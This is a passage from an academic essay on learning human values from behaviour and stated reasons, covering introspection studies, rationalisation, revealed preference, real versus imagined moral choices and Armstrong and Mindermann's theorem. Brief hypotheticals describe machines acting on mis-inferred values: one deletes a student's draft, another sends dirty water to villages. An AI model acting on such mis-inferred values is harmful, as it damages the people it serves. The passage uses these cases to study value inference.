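Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also said whether they had used any of three shortcuts: deciding on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they considered, or noting only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much. The researchers fitted models of these strategies to each person's choices and compared the results with what the person had said.

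The correlation between a participant's reported weights and the weights inferred from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many participants had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less good at describing their overall method. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

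In the last two studies, each new participant saw all of one original participant's choices and tried to work out that person's weights and method. Unlike the original participants, these observers earned a bonus for accuracy. Even so, the original participants' average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and they were more likely to identify the right method.

Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results of the studies of homes. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. They expected 36% of people to succeed on method, which was almost exactly right.

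These results don't prove that people observed their own thinking, because participants may have drawn on knowledge of themselves that the observers lacked, such as a memory of having hated a small flat. However, participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Accuracy also varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured explained why. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* suggests testing whether attention explains this variation by training people to attend to their own thinking, then checking whether their reported weights match their choices more closely.

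The larger limitation for value learning is that the choices were not mainly moral. Few people mind admitting that they care about kitchens, but Morris and colleagues point out that people may want to hide their social biases or remain ignorant of them. Someone who gives patients lower priority for a kidney because they are on public assistance has a motive to report giving that factor less weight than she did.

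These findings can both be right, because they concern different kinds of influence. Nisbett and Wilson asked about things that people hardly regard as considerations, such as the position of stockings on a table, whereas Morris and colleagues asked about considerations that were listed and labelled for participants. Moral cases can be of either kind. Studies that describe kidney patients by age, drinking and health resemble the tables of homes, so participants can probably say quite accurately how much age counted. In the boxcar stories, nothing drew attention to the difference between harming someone as a means and harming them as a side effect, and few people could cite it.

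### Rationalisation as a source of values

A reason that did not produce an act may still be worth keeping. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) describes rationalisation as working out, after an act, which beliefs and desires would have made it rational, and often then adopting them. Cushman argues that this practice, which seems to compound mistakes, is useful on average because much of our behaviour comes from instincts, habits and social norms, which involve no reasoning but which evolution, reward and culture have shaped to serve us fairly well.

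Cushman's simplest example is an infant who crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then explains the retreat by supposing that heights are dangerous, it is wrong about why it pulled back but has gained a true belief. Women in Fiji avoid certain seafood during pregnancy because it is taboo, and most of the forbidden species are toxic. A woman who decides that she avoids a fish because it is dangerous may be wrong about her motive, but she can now work out that she shouldn't feed it to her baby. Cushman calls this kind of explanation a "useful fiction".

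He compares the process to inverse reinforcement learning, with people inferring their own desires and beliefs from what they have just done:

P(desires, beliefs | act) ∝ P(act | desires, beliefs) × P(desires, beliefs)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the probability that someone with those desires and beliefs would act in this way, and the second is how plausible those desires and beliefs were beforehand. Cushman imagines a woman who recoils from a snake and wonders why she did. "Snakes bite" and "snakes shoot crossbows" would explain her reaction equally well, so the first term is the same for both. If she initially gives "snakes bite" a probability of 0.2 and "snakes shoot crossbows" a probability of one in a million, she should conclude that the former is 200,000 times as probable as the latter.

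Prejudice can enter through the same term. If Bert's neighbours all say that the children of mixed marriages suffer, he will find that belief plausible beforehand and may adopt it to explain his revulsion. He would then have a false belief as well as a prejudice, and would be harder to argue with.

Cushman accepts that rationalisation sometimes does harm, but *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) objects that he has not shown that it is right even on average. Whether it helps depends on the domain, and in many important ones it probably doesn't. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, suggest that it may help by making people more predictable to one another. On that view, a false reason could still be a good guide to what the person who gives it will do next.

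Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020), in *The rationale of rationalization*, broadly accept the idea of a useful fiction, but find Cushman unclear about whether beliefs and desires are real or fictional. If they are fictional, a learner can't discover the real desire behind a false explanation. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions how strong that evidence is.

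Another problem is that Cushman mostly uses "useful" to mean useful for survival and reproduction. A person may instinctively want revenge, construct a principle of honour to explain it, and later regret both.

There is better evidence that people adopt such reasons than that they benefit from doing so. Cushman cites an experiment in which researchers tricked people into believing that they had subliminally chosen one of two holiday destinations, such as Greece or Thailand. People came to like the destination they thought they had chosen more than they had before. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in choice blindness experiments can likewise come to prefer the option they originally rejected. In these cases the experimenter had made the choice, so it contained no wisdom for people to extract.

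Still, a learner that discarded every rationalisation would miss some of people's values. A woman might divide food equally because her family always did, but say, when asked why, that everyone deserves an equal share. That principle did not produce her habit, but it appeals to her, and years later she might protest when her employer gives the whole bonus to the managers. A learner that had discarded her stated reason as false could not explain her protest.

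### Testing a stated reason

A learner could test a stated reason by checking whether it predicts the person's verdicts in new cases, whether the verdict changes when the cited feature is removed, and whether the person sticks to the reason when doing so requires a sacrifice. Each test can mislead. For example, Victor never flies. He says and believes that this is because of the emissions, but the real reason is that he is afraid of flying.

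If Victor avoids flying because of emissions, as he says, he should turn down a cheap flight to Rome and a free one to Lisbon, and he does. But he would also turn them down if he were afraid of flying. New cases are informative only if the rival explanations make different predictions about them. A better test would be to offer him a cruise that burns as much fuel per passenger as a flight. If he happily accepts, emissions probably aren't why he avoids planes.

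The learner could remove the cited feature by asking whether Victor would board a plane that produced no emissions. He says no and starts to talk about airport queues, so the learner rightly concludes that emissions weren't his reason. The same test would mislead the learner about Victor's sister Clara, who is equally afraid of flying but has also given up her car for the sake of the climate. She refuses the clean plane too, because her fear is enough to keep her on the ground. But her concern about emissions is genuine, and would keep her there even if a therapist cured the fear. To discover this, the learner has to vary the fear and the emissions separately, and ask about a flight that pollutes but doesn't frighten her.

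The person also has to believe in the change. In the study of Julie and Mark by Royzman and colleagues, students who had heard that no harm would follow still expected it, so their unchanged verdicts did not show that harm was irrelevant to them. Someone who has just given a reason may also change their next answer to be consistent with it. The *Rabbit, Run* study avoided this by giving different versions to different people, but this shows only the average effect of a feature, not its effect on any one reader.

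Fear can lead someone to make the same sacrifices as principle would, even though sacrifice seems like the hardest test of principle to fake. Victor has spent extra time and money for years to avoid flying. He spends two days on trains to reach a wedding in Athens, while his relatives fly there in a few hours. He looks principled, but his fear of flying would have led him to do the same. Clara's decision to give up her car is better evidence because fear gave her no reason to make it. Failing the test isn't conclusive either, because people sometimes abandon a value they sincerely hold when keeping it becomes hard enough.

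Now suppose that after ten years of explaining why he doesn't fly, Victor sells his car and starts to campaign for cheaper trains. He would still refuse the clean plane, so emissions don't explain why he avoids flying. But his fear of flying doesn't explain why he sold the car. A machine that booked his travel would need to account for the fear, and one that advised him on heating his house would need to account for his new concern about the climate.

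## When what people say and what they do disagree

Victor says he avoids planes, and he does, so an observer only has to work out why. Other people's actions conflict with what they say. A smoker says he wants to quit, but buys a packet every morning. Hannah says in a survey that she cares a great deal about hens' welfare, then buys the cheapest eggs in the shop.

An observer who infers preferences from choices will rely on the eggs Hannah bought rather than her survey answers, because she spent money on the eggs and nothing on the survey. But revealed preference assumes that people's choices serve their preferences, and that assumption can fail in ordinary ways.

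### Acts that people disown

Hannah may have read "farm fresh" on the box and thought the hens live outdoors. She may have bought the same box every week for ten years without looking at the others. Or the village shop may sell only one kind. A false belief, a habit or a lack of options would explain the purchase without showing that she cares little about hens, and she might be dismayed to learn how they live.

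The smoker knows what he is buying and could walk past the shop, but he gives in through weakness of will. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) use a similar smoker to illustrate how a model can predict someone's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value.

People also do things they don't want because they are still learning. A new chess player who loses her queen on the sixth move was not trying to lose it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how an observer can infer what a person wants while that person is gradually learning to act well. It proves guarantees for some methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

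A machine that did Hannah's shopping from her old receipts would keep ordering the same eggs. Her survey answer might correct it, but survey answers can be unreliable too. It is easy to claim to care about hens, and most people would think better of her for it. She may also be sincere but wrong about what she would do in the shop.

### Imagined and real choices

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) tested how far people's moral answers differ from their acts. The researchers gave 20 people £20 each. On each of 20 trials, participants could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to another person, and the full £1 prevented it. They had met this person and had felt a mild sample shock themselves. They watched the person's hand react in a video they believed was live. At the end, they could multiply the money they had left by a random number of up to ten.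 Another 26 people only read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

The readers said they would keep £1.53 on average. The people with real money kept an average of £12.52, and all of them kept something. Of 88 other people, 74% had predicted that real stakes would make participants keep less.

The readers could make themselves sound good without consequences, but that can't fully explain why their answers differed from the choices people made with real money. The researchers also ran three more imaginary versions, each closer to the real task than the last. In the closest, 15 people met the other person, felt the sample shock and worked through all 20 trials, knowing that the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people with real money, although their choices had no more consequences than the readers' answers.

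The written description also differed from the real task because readers had to say whether they would spend their £20 to make sure that no shocks got through or keep the money at the other person's expense. The average and spread of their answers match what we would see if two of the 26 readers kept all £20 and the rest kept nothing. In the real task, people could compromise, and they spent about 37p per trial, but readers who would have done the same had no obvious way to say so.

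There are other reasons for caution. The real group had signed up for a study of economic decisions, which may have made keeping the money seem like the goal. The person receiving the shocks was an accomplice of the researchers, and the video was a recording. The researchers excluded four people who seriously doubted the set-up and found no clear link between the other participants' doubts and how much money they kept, but 20 people are too few to rule one out.

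Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared imagined and real choices in a version of the trolley problem. In a laboratory, each of 192 students faced two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. Another 83 students read about the same situation and said whether they would press the button. Of these, 34% said they would leave the five mice to be shocked, compared with 16% of the students in the laboratory who did so.

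Both groups had earlier rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice someone for the greater good in ten imaginary dilemmas. These ratings predicted what students said they would do with the mice, but the researchers found no significant link with what students in the laboratory did. Students who had approved more of such sacrifices did press the real button faster, and felt less doubt and discomfort.

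Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge events they have never experienced, or may use their answers about imagined situations to display their virtue. Bostyn says in Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018) that with imaginary choices "we are free to pick the option that is most socially acceptable". He adds that students who pressed the real button often seemed apologetic afterwards.

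Other psychologists disputed how much the experiment had shown. Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt pointed out that finding a link in one group and none in the other does not show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted the point but replied that the study was too small for such a test to be conclusive. Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene combined each student's ratings of acting and of not acting into a single score, and found a weak link with real decisions that just missed the usual threshold for significance. Bostyn and Roets objected to the combined score, and also argued that such a weak link would be of little use for prediction.

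The questions also differed. In the ten dilemmas, people were asked how appropriate an act was, whereas in the imaginary mouse dilemma they were asked, "Would you press the button?" People can answer these two kinds of question differently even when both are hypothetical. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between judgment and choice of action in moral dilemmas*, found that a close relationship with the potential victim affected what people said they would do more than it affected what they judged acceptable. Someone can consistently think it acceptable to sacrifice his brother and say he wouldn't do it.

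The students' beliefs also make their conduct harder to interpret. On average, they were 55% sure that no mouse would receive a shock. The results still held without the most sceptical students, and most students had felt very uncomfortable. But a student who suspects a bluff reveals less about how they weigh the suffering of mice.

Later experiments replaced the mice with people and used real shocks. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn and colleagues asked 794 participants to choose between letting two people receive a painful shock and giving it to a third. According to the paper, answers to imaginary dilemmas predicted these choices moderately well. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

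Answers to imaginary dilemmas can help predict what people do years later. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, had 301 people decide which of other participants' one-dollar bonuses a trolley would destroy. Those who had always minimised deaths in imaginary dilemmas four or five years earlier were about 13 percentage points more likely to always minimise the number of bonuses destroyed. However, a dollar is a small stake, and the earlier answers less reliably predicted who would pull the lever when doing so would not reduce the number of bonuses destroyed.

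About a third of the participants in Bostyn's human experiment switched when they made the decision a second time. Most of those who switched wanted to share the pain fairly, since the person or pair they had spared the first time had not yet suffered, so they may have followed the same value both times. A learner that recorded only the number of people shocked would miss that value, and could treat the switch as inconsistency or as a weak preference between harming one person and harming two.

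### One route, several preferences

Owain Evans, who asked whether going to the party was a bias or a value, tried with his co-authors to infer people's preferences together with their errors. In their example, Alice is looking for somewhere to eat in a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. She walks past the turning to the nearer donut branch and takes the shortest route to the café. This leads her past the second branch, where she stops and eats donuts.

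Alice may have given in to temptation. In a common model called hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses value with delay, steeply at first and then more slowly. The value now of a reward *R* that is *d* steps away is

R / (1 + kd)

where *k* sets how strongly the person discounts the future. Suppose, to simplify the researchers' model and invent some numbers, that donuts are worth 5 to Alice and the café meal 8, that the second donut branch is three minutes away and the café five, and that *k* is 1. When she sets off, the donuts are worth 5/4 = 1.25 and the meal 8/6 = 1.33, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts are worth 5, but the meal is still two minutes away and worth only 8/3 = 2.67. She goes in, although she values the meal more.

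The same walk supports other conclusions if the observer makes other assumptions about Alice:

- If she didn't know that the nearer donut branch was open, she may have wanted donuts all along.
- If she thinks the second branch makes better donuts, she also wanted donuts, and made no mistake at all.
- If she often acts at random, the walk says little about what she likes.

Beth, in the same town, takes a longer route that avoids the second donut branch, and eats at the café. She may have foreseen that she would give in to temptation if she passed it, as Alice did. But if the noodle shop is closed, she may have been heading there and settled for the café when she found it shut.

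Evans and colleagues wrote a program that compares many possible people. Each has preferences, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a discount rate and a degree of randomness, and each either foresees her own temptations or doesn't. The program weighs each person by how well she would account for the route and how plausible she was beforehand, which is the rule Cushman used to describe how people explain their own acts. The result is a probability for each combination of preferences and errors, so the program may find that Alice either prefers the café and lacks foresight, or prefers donuts and doesn't know the town.

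The researchers also asked people to explain the routes. One group of 120 participants knew that the walker was well informed and had seen her go to the café twice before. They found temptation the most plausible explanation. Participants who saw a single walk without this background more often mentioned a false belief or a simple preference, as the program also predicted.

In a final test, the walker ate donuts twice and went to the café once, taking Beth's detour. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, because a detour around a donut shop makes sense for someone who wants to resist donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also thought she preferred the café. A learner that did not account for temptation would infer that she preferred donuts and treat the detour as noise.

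The 59% is barely more than half, so the test shows mainly that the evidence is ambiguous. The figure also depended on how likely the researchers assumed random behaviour was, and rose when they assumed it was less likely. Agreement with human onlookers shows that a program reasons as onlookers do, but Alice and Beth are only paths on a grid, so there was no real walker who could say what she had wanted. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than other people's guesses.

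The program could account only for the kinds of error its designers had included. Habit was not one of them, so if Alice had turned into the donut shop because she does so every Tuesday, the program would have had to attribute this to a preference, a false belief, a temptation or chance. Adding more kinds of error helps the program judge Alice more fairly, but it also means that more explanations fit her behaviour. If there is no limit on the errors an observer may assume, any behaviour is consistent with any values.

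### What a platform learns from engagement

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that online platforms can serve people badly even when they mean well. Their example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, so the host can't tell from the eating alone whether to refill it. A platform that counts clicks and viewing time as signs of enjoyment will offer more in both cases.

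Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. The thoughtful self decides whether to open the app. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user automatically goes on to the next. If it doesn't, the thoughtful self decides whether to stay.

Suppose Nora watches short videos. Each video that still interests her thoughtful self is worth *v* on average, and the time it takes would be worth *W* if she spent it on something else. After each video, there is a probability *q* that her thoughtful self wants more, and a probability *p* that her impulsive self carries her on regardless. Her average benefit from a session and the average number of videos she watches are then

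benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

videos watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the period when she wants to be there, and the second covers the time after that, when she no longer wants to be there but can't stop. The platform records the number of videos she watches but not the benefit to her. If *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1, four versions of the platform might compare as follows.

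| What Nora's app shows | Videos she watches | Benefit to Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Videos that interest her for 10 items, with no impulsive pull (p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Better videos that interest her for 14 items, with no impulsive pull | 14 | 7 |
| The original videos, made harder to stop watching (p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| The original videos, made harder still to stop watching (p = 0.85) | 0 | 0 |

The second and third versions look equally successful to the platform, though one is worth seven times as much to Nora as the other. In the fourth, she expects a session to leave her worse off, so she stops opening the app. A platform that kept increasing the impulsive pull would see her watch more and more, and then quit without warning.

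Kleinberg and colleagues don't think everything with an impulsive pull is bad. A funny, gripping video may be both harder to stop watching and more worth watching. In that case, more viewing can mean more benefit, up to a point. Their model is theoretical, but they cite experiments in which people induced to give up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier.

The model also implies that Nora's choice to open the app is better evidence of what she endorses than her watching the fourteenth video, because her thoughtful self makes that choice. Deleting the app or setting a timer, much like Beth's detour, would be better evidence still. This only works for people who can foresee their own temptations, and not for someone like Alice, who would open the app every evening expecting to stay five minutes and be surprised each time she stayed longer.

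Treating the thoughtful self as the real one is also an assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly take its side, which seems reasonable for crisps and endless videos. But Nora might love wasting an evening on silly videos, and disapprove afterwards only because her parents taught her that idleness is shameful. A platform that served her thoughtful self would then be serving her parents' values rather than her own.

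### When the measure is at fault

Sometimes people's words and conduct only appear to disagree, because the observer has measured one of them badly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows how this can happen with people's opinions of AI systems.

The analysis used existing data on 1,396 people who had said how much they valued each of seven attributes in an AI system's responses, such as being factual, safe or creative. The participants then talked to several AI models and scored 29,347 responses on a scale from 1 to 100. If their scores matched their stated priorities, people who said they cared more about facts should have given more credit for factual responses.

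The researchers first measured the attributes from the text, counting numbers and capitalised words for factual and informative responses, and phrases that expressed caution for safety. With these measures, people's stated priorities had no relation to what they rewarded. Ranking an attribute one standard deviation higher changed the credit people gave for it by 0.00 points on average.

They then rated each response using other participants' opinions of the model that wrote it, so a response counted as factual if others had found its model especially factual. With this measure, the same difference in priorities raised the credit by 0.85 points. A third measure, which weighted features of the text by how well they predicted people's perceptions, gave an increase of 0.33 points, though this was not clearly distinguishable from the other two results.

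The first measure, a count of numbers and capital letters, was almost unrelated to how factual people found a response, and someone who cares about facts has no reason to reward capital letters. An observer with only that measure might still have concluded that people don't know what they want, or don't mean what they say.

The better match could have come from averaging many opinions, or from a general impression that some models are good at everything, since models that scored well on one attribute tended to score well on the rest. Chen and colleagues tested the second explanation by pairing people's priorities with the wrong attributes, for example their concern for safety with a model's reputation for creativity. The match disappeared, so a general impression of quality can't fully explain it, although averaging may still account for part of the advantage over the text measures.

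People's stated preferences about concrete features matched how they scored responses. Participants gave longer responses higher scores, but the effect was weaker among those who had asked for shorter ones in earlier conversations. How participants ranked the seven abstract attributes had no detectable relationship to their taste for length. Asking Hannah about length is therefore a better way to learn how long an answer she would like than asking whether she values helpfulness.

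These were opinions about chatbots from late 2023, and giving a score required no sacrifice, so the study can't show how well people live up to their moral principles. It also gives little reason to think individuals can be predicted. A model that ignored who gave the scores ordered 65.8% of pairs of responses correctly, and adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points.

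Likewise, the price Hannah pays for eggs is a poor measure of her concern for hens if she misread the label or had only one box to choose from. But suppose a learner has checked that she knows how the hens live, has the money, and could buy a box from hens kept outdoors for ten pence more from the same shelf. If she still takes the cheaper box and says that hens matter a great deal to her, her words and conduct really conflict, and the learner can't find out which to believe by measuring better.

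## Telling a value from a mistake

Hannah's words conflict with her conduct, so a learner that takes one as evidence of her values must treat the other as a mistake or a pretence. Moral verdicts can raise the same problem even when they are consistent.

Ruth reads two stories about a waterworks. In one, an engineer opens a valve that lets dirty water into a village's supply, and ten people fall ill. In the other, an engineer finds the valve already open and could close it with one turn, but walks on, and ten people fall ill. Both engineers know what will happen. Ruth condemns the one who opened the valve and excuses the one who left it open, and she judges similar pairs of stories about fires, medicines and faulty brakes the same way.

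Many people lean this way, as the boxcar stories showed. Psychologists who think the difference between acting and failing to act is morally irrelevant call the pattern omission bias. Other people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. A learner could explain Ruth's verdicts as a mistake, as a value, or in some much stranger way.

The explanations matter once a machine acts on them. Suppose a machine runs the waterworks, and dirty water is flowing towards the village, where it will make ten people ill. The machine could divert the water to a farm, where it would make one person ill.

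| What Ruth values | How she arrives at her verdicts | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm, and above all harm by action | She applies this value correctly | Leaves the water alone |
| Avoiding harm, however it comes about | Omission bias makes her overlook harm that someone merely allowed | Diverts the water to the farm |
| Giving exactly these verdicts | She gives the verdicts she wants to give | Ignores the water and brings her more engineers to judge |
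| Nothing | She would give these verdicts whatever she valued | Anything, since no outcome is better than another |
| Causing harm, and above all harm by action | She gets it exactly wrong every time | Sends dirty water to every village it can reach |

All five explanations predict all of Ruth's verdicts. The idea that she values harm is implausible, but it is hard to say what in the evidence rules it out.

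### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that nothing in her behaviour does. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what she values, and a planner *p*, the process that turns *R* into behaviour, with all its biases. The result is a policy *π*, a rule for what she does in every possible situation. A decomposition is any pair for which

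p(R) = π

If giving a verdict counts as something Ruth does, each row of the table is a decomposition of her behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows *π* exactly, which is far better data than any real learner will have. Even so, every reward function *R* belongs to some decomposition of *π*, because there is a planner that ignores *R* and always produces *π*. The proof is trivial, as they say, but it shows that behaviour puts no limit on what a person might value unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

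More verdicts of the same kind therefore can't help the learner tell Ruth's values from her mistakes. If she judges another thousand pairs of engineers in the same way, the learner becomes more certain of *π* but not of *R*.

A researcher may learn more by showing Ruth the two stories side by side, but her answer still won't establish whether she values the distinction. Suppose she is slightly embarrassed and now condemns both engineers. If she cares only about harm, the comparison has helped her notice a mistake. If she values the distinction, the pressure to look consistent has led her to make one. Her answer rules out some theories, such as that she values the distinction and never gives in to pressure, but she could still value it under a different planner. The tests of Victor's reasons for not flying worked only because they relied on assumptions about how frightened people and principled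 people behave.

This problem is worse than the one Ng and Russell found in inverse reinforcement learning, where many reward functions fit the behaviour of someone who pursues their rewards without error. Watching people in more settings can reduce that ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that if the environments are varied enough, the inferred rewards will carry over to new ones, even if they don't fully determine the reward function. Such results assume we know the planner, which is how a person turns rewards into behaviour. If we don't, even a record of the person's behaviour in every possible environment would not be enough to identify their rewards.

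Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly a machine could do if it acted without knowing *R*. They measure this by regret, the difference between the most reward the machine could have obtained and what it did obtain. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, originally about corrupted reward signals, implies that for any policy *m* the machine might follow,

largest regret of m under any R ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy under any R

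Suppose the machine must choose between two options, one worth 1 and the other −1, and has no idea which is which. If it simply picks one, it may get the worse option and have a regret of 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin, it gets 0 on average, which is a regret of 1, or half the worst possible. It can't guarantee anything better. The theorem doesn't imply that such losses are likely. A machine with good reason to think some reward functions more probable than others could expect to do much better, but it can't get that reason from behaviour alone.

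### Why simplicity does not help

When countless theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. One could reply to Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner should do the same, since the theory that Ruth values harm but always fails to cause it seems needlessly complicated.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the shortest program for Ruth's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Anyone who has a decomposition can recover her policy by running the planner on the reward function, which takes perhaps 100 extra bits. So no decomposition can be shorter than about 999,900 bits. But three degenerate decompositions are nearly that short, because each consists of her policy and a few extra instructions:

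- The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner produces Ruth's policy whatever the reward.
- The reward function gives 1 to whatever Ruth actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and the planner is greedy, meaning that it picks the act with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward function gives −1 to whatever Ruth actually does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the act with the lowest immediate reward.

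Under the zero reward function, Ruth values nothing. Under the greedy planner, she wants only to give the verdicts she gives. Under the negative rewards, she hates every verdict she gives and chooses it for that reason. If each of these decompositions takes 1,000,100 bits, none is more than 200 bits above the minimum.

A separate argument concerns inverted values. For any planner *p*, Armstrong and Mindermann define −*p* as the planner that does with each reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Then

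(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so the pair (−*p*, −*R*) fits Ruth's behaviour exactly as well as (*p*, *R*). It takes only a few extra bits to insert two minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a Ruth who pursues good ends from one who pursues the opposite ends perversely.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language in which basic operations, such as inserting a minus sign or picking the highest number, are short to write. They need this condition because someone could contrive a language in which the correct decomposition is written as the single symbol 0. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but the condition is mild.

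They conjecture that the correct decomposition is much longer than the degenerate ones, and offer several arguments but no proof. A correct decomposition has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, digits from people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. In Ruth's case, the decomposition would have to state how much less she minds harm that someone allows in stories about fires, medicines or her own family, and how much of each difference is a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which answer to a gambling puzzle was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. A decomposition therefore contains choices that *π* doesn't settle,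 and each of them adds length.

These arguments are plausible but not conclusive. If the conjecture is false, the correct decomposition roughly ties with the degenerate ones instead of ranking below them. It ties with its own inversion whether or not the conjecture is true.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the degenerate pairs among the simplest. Requiring only the planner or only the reward function to be simple favours them even more, because one half of each pair is almost empty. Requiring both halves to be equally complex would exclude these three pairs, but would admit others that split the explanation of behaviour between planner and reward function just as arbitrarily.

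One objection is that people are physical things, not pairs of functions. A brain that competently pursues good outcomes might be simpler than one that pursues bad outcomes and reliably fails, even though adding two minus signs to a program is easy. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replies that preferences are an interpretation that observers choose to adopt, not a fact about the world. The theorem doesn't establish this, since someone who thinks that desires are real states of the brain can accept the mathematics and still hope to find them there.

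An example in an appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann gives this hope some support. A poker player with a very strong hand calls a confident bet from her opponent. She may want his money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better cards. These aims are opposites, but an observer who could read the program in her head would see whether it relied on the cards or on the opponent's manner. The observer would still need to work out what the program's variables stand for, because they aren't labelled in the brain.

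Examining how Ruth reaches her judgement might show that she sees the engineer who walked on as less of a cause of the illness, as Cushman and Young's findings suggest. This would support omission bias as the explanation, unless judging someone to be less of a cause is itself part of what she values.

### Normative assumptions

To infer values from behaviour, a learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a value and what counts as an error. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

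Some of these assumptions are easy to accept. If people rarely value harm for its own sake, the explanation in the bottom row of the table is very unlikely. If their conduct is usually related to their values, the explanation that Ruth values nothing is also very unlikely. But neither assumption settles whether Ruth's values distinguish acts from omissions or omission bias distorts her concern for harm. Assuming that people make few mistakes would favour the first explanation, but only because it attributes fewer mistakes to Ruth.

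People constantly attribute values and mistakes to each other, and they often agree. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who hates anchovies but takes a tin off the shelf. Anyone who knows Ben will conclude that he meant to take tuna. People can even do this for strangers. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want scorpions in his bedroom, because he presumably values his health.

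This doesn't refute the theorem, which applies to people as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. A machine could adopt the same assumptions, and would then agree with everyone else about Ben and the tin. Agreement is less reassuring in Ruth's case, because if all her neighbours excuse the engineer who walked on, they may share either her value or her bias.

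#### Building in known biases

Psychologists have described many biases, and programmers can build them into a planner, as Evans and colleagues did with temptation. If they choose the right bias, an observer can learn more about a person's preferences than if she were perfectly rational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so the observer can't infer her preference from her path. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she wants more.

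A learner that assumes the wrong bias can badly misjudge what a person values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, but a learner that attributed her late nights to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

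This approach also takes the list of biases as given. Calling Ruth's pattern "omission bias" assumes that the distinction between acts and omissions is not one of her values, when the learner was trying to find out whether it is.

#### Learning the planner from known goals

An observer that knows what people want in some tasks can see how they go wrong there and correct for the same errors elsewhere. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated walkers on 14-by-14 grids, each with a reward or penalty on seven squares. Some walkers planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, and others overconfident or underconfident. Some gave in to temptation like Alice, and some foresaw it and avoided it like Beth. Each of these six kinds also had a version that chose its moves with some randomness, for twelve kinds in all.

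The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how a walker plans, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the walker's moves. One method first trained the network on 7,000 grids with known rewards. Another, without access to the walker's rewards, started with a network trained to plan almost perfectly and then adjusted it to fit the walker's moves. The researchers scored each method by the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards to plan.

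| What the learner assumed | Share of possible reward, averaged over all walkers |
|---|---|
| It knows the rewards in 7,000 of the grids | 89.5% |
| Walkers are close to perfect planners, and it can learn their errors | 86.4% |
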